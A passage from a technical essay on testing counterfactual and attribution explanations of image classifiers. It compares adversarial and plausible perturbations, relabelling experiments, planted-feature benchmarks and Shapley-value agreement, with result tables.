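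The improvement, though small, matters more than the number of flips because it suggests that the classifier had been using the tracks as a shortcut on real images. The example also shows that someone has to look at the pictures, because the direction stood for a central view down a receding track, not for rails in general as its automatic label suggested.

Goldwasser and Hooker take a simpler approach and average the named changes over 100 counterfactuals. By this measure, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were important to a classifier that predicts whether a celebrity is young. But each counterfactual is specific to one image, so an average that shows which changes recur doesn't show that any one of them would change the prediction for every face.

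### Training a new model on the perturbations

Researchers can run the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on references made by any method. If a new network trained on the relabelled references classifies unmodified images better than chance, the perturbations carry information about the label. Perturbations from a standard attack passed this test, but those from Nakkiran's attack failed.

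Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, compared adversarial perturbations with counterfactuals designed to be plausible. Their search for these counterfactuals favors images typical of the target class and limits the number of pixels that change. One of their data sets, WaterBirds, contains land birds and water birds, mostly in front of matching backgrounds. The table gives results on unmodified test images. The worst group is water birds on land backgrounds, which had only 56 training images.

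| Training images | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, Euclidean distance | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial, maximum norm | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| Counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues' method | 88.6% | 63.0% |
| Plausible counterfactual | 86.5% | 76.1% |
| Original images and labels | 87.6% | 65.0% |

A network that always predicted the more common bird would get 0% on the worst group, so all four kinds of perturbation apparently carry information about the label. The paper defines the target class as different from the true one but also says that it was chosen uniformly at random, which can't both be true with two classes. On either reading, though, a new network wouldn't learn the correct labels from the visible birds.

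The plausible perturbations seem to carry more information about the bird and less about the background. Sadiku and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is for training a better classifier. But an explanation of the original classifier that uses these perturbations as references could understate how much that classifier relies on the background. The network trained on plausible counterfactuals did 11 points better on the worst group than one trained ordinarily, so it apparently relies less on the background than the classifier that produced the counterfactuals.

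Even plausible perturbations can be hard to see here, so the published examples magnify them 40 times. People would presumably still call the altered water bird a water bird, which makes the reference adversarial even though such perturbations carry information about the label.

The experiment averages over a whole training set and tests the entire change, while an attribution may credit only part of that change. A closer test would apply the change only at the pixels with the highest attributions before training the new network. If the new network fails to learn, it may have fitted the visible content and ignored a faint pattern that was there. The experiment therefore also needs a control that runs the same training on perturbations from a standard attack, to show whether the set-up can detect such patterns at all.

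### Planting a known feature

The most demanding test, and the only one with a known answer, requires training a new model. Researchers add a pattern that correlates with the label to the training images and train a model on them. They remove the pattern from test images to confirm that the model relies on it, then check whether the explanation identifies it.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that the tag correlated with smiling. They also used synthetic images of a square on a plain background. The square's brightness determined the label, but the background's brightness correlated with it in training, and the network learned to use the background.

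The table compares four methods of making counterfactuals. It gives the share of attempts that flipped the model's prediction and the share of those flips that carried over to the copy. The next column shows how often the counterfactual changed the dominant one of the two competing features, relative to how often that feature really dominates, so it can exceed 100%. The last column shows what share of the model's errors on data without the planted link disappeared after a simulated user who knows the truth corrected the training data using the counterfactuals.

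| Data and method | Flipped | Carried over | Dominant feature changed | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces, ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Tagged faces, DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| Tagged faces, FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 86.6% | 8.3% |
| Tagged faces, SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Squares, ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Squares, DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
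| Squares, FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
| Squares, SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |

On the tagged faces, all four methods did fairly well at changing the dominant feature. But seven out of eight of DiME's flips didn't carry over, and its counterfactuals were almost useless for correcting the model. A change can evidently fall on the right part of an image and still be adversarial, so checking that a heat map covers the planted feature isn't enough. ACE's 100% on the squares is less impressive because ACE flipped only 3.4% of the images.

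The share of errors removed varies greatly between papers. Bender, Kunz and colleagues repeated the comparison on the squares with four random seeds and a somewhat different procedure. This time DiME removed 69% of the errors, FastDiME 66%, and ACE 39% with an equally large standard deviation. SCE again removed the most, 91%, followed by their new method with 77%. SCE's lead is therefore fairly credible, but the other methods' low scores in the earlier paper are not.

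Adversarial references may even help remove errors. The later paper uses a second classifier, trained without the planted link, to check whether a counterfactual changed the true class. Images whose true class didn't change are added to the training set with their original labels. An image with an invisible perturbation that fools only the explained model would also be added, as long as it passed a check that it looks like ordinary data. The procedure would then amount to adversarial training, which can improve a model even if nobody has found the planted feature.

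Planted tests can also be too easy. Bender, Kunz and colleagues planted a link with water jets in a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats by using a direction from their dictionary to select the training images. Their method then had to find that same direction. A feature that matches no single direction in the dictionary would be a harder test.

Knowing a model's formula doesn't always determine a unique correct attribution. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models whose formulas are known and the correct attributions for them, but it computes those attributions relative to a reference. A method that uses a different reference can disagree with them without being wrong about the model.

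Zhuo and Ge tested their method on synthetic data with known Shapley values, which give each variable its average contribution over all orders in which the variables could be added. Agreement with these values was 0.83 for their method, 0.81 for references drawn from the data and 0.71 for an all-zero reference. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values directly, reached 0.90. But Shapley values also depend on what replaces a missing variable, so agreement partly depends on whether a method uses the same replacement rule as the benchmark.

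The tag and the background are both visible, so finding them doesn't show that a method can find a non-robust feature or ignore meaningless sensitivity. A better benchmark would plant a visible feature and a faint one, and also make the model sensitive to a faint pattern that carries no information about the label. Fitting the model to wrong labels, as Nakkiran did, is one way to create that sensitivity. The informative and uninformative data sets are a small version of such a benchmark, and the nearest boundary point fails it as a reference input.

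### Reading the results together

The table below applies to a model that classified the original image correctly. It leaves out the results of three tests that don't separate a used feature from sensitivity by themselves. Changing the norm and applying the change to other inputs give the same results in both data sets of the linear example, and planting a feature tests the method rather than a particular explanation.

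"Retrained networks" are trained on the same data from new random weights. "Real references" means an average over real inputs of the other class. The "new network" is trained on the relabelled perturbations and tested on unmodified images. An actual perturbation can mix a feature with noise. The results may then match no row, and the visible and faint parts need separate tests.

| What people see | Retrained networks | Credit with real references | New network | Verdict | Basis |
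|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible change that turns the image into the new class | Flip | Remains | Beats guessing | Robust feature | Reasoning |
| A visible change, such as a tag or background, that leaves the true class the same | Flip | Remains | Beats guessing | Robust feature, though not part of what defines the class | Published for planted features, by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues; the last two results are reasoning |
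| No visible change | Flip | Remains | Beats guessing | Non-robust feature | Published for whole training sets, by Ilyas and colleagues; reasoning for a single image and for real references |
| No visible change | Don't flip | Remains | Beats guessing | Non-robust feature that the other networks missed | Reasoning |
| No visible change | Don't flip | Disappears | No better than guessing | Sensitivity without label information | Published, by Nakkiran; reasoning for real references |
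| No visible change | Flip | Disappears | No better than guessing | Sensitivity without label information, shared by several networks | Reasoning, supported by the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues |
| A visible change that flips the model only together with a faint pattern | Don't flip | Disappears for the faint pattern | No better than guessing when trained on the faint pattern | Sensitivity without label information, as far as the faint pattern is concerned | Reasoning |
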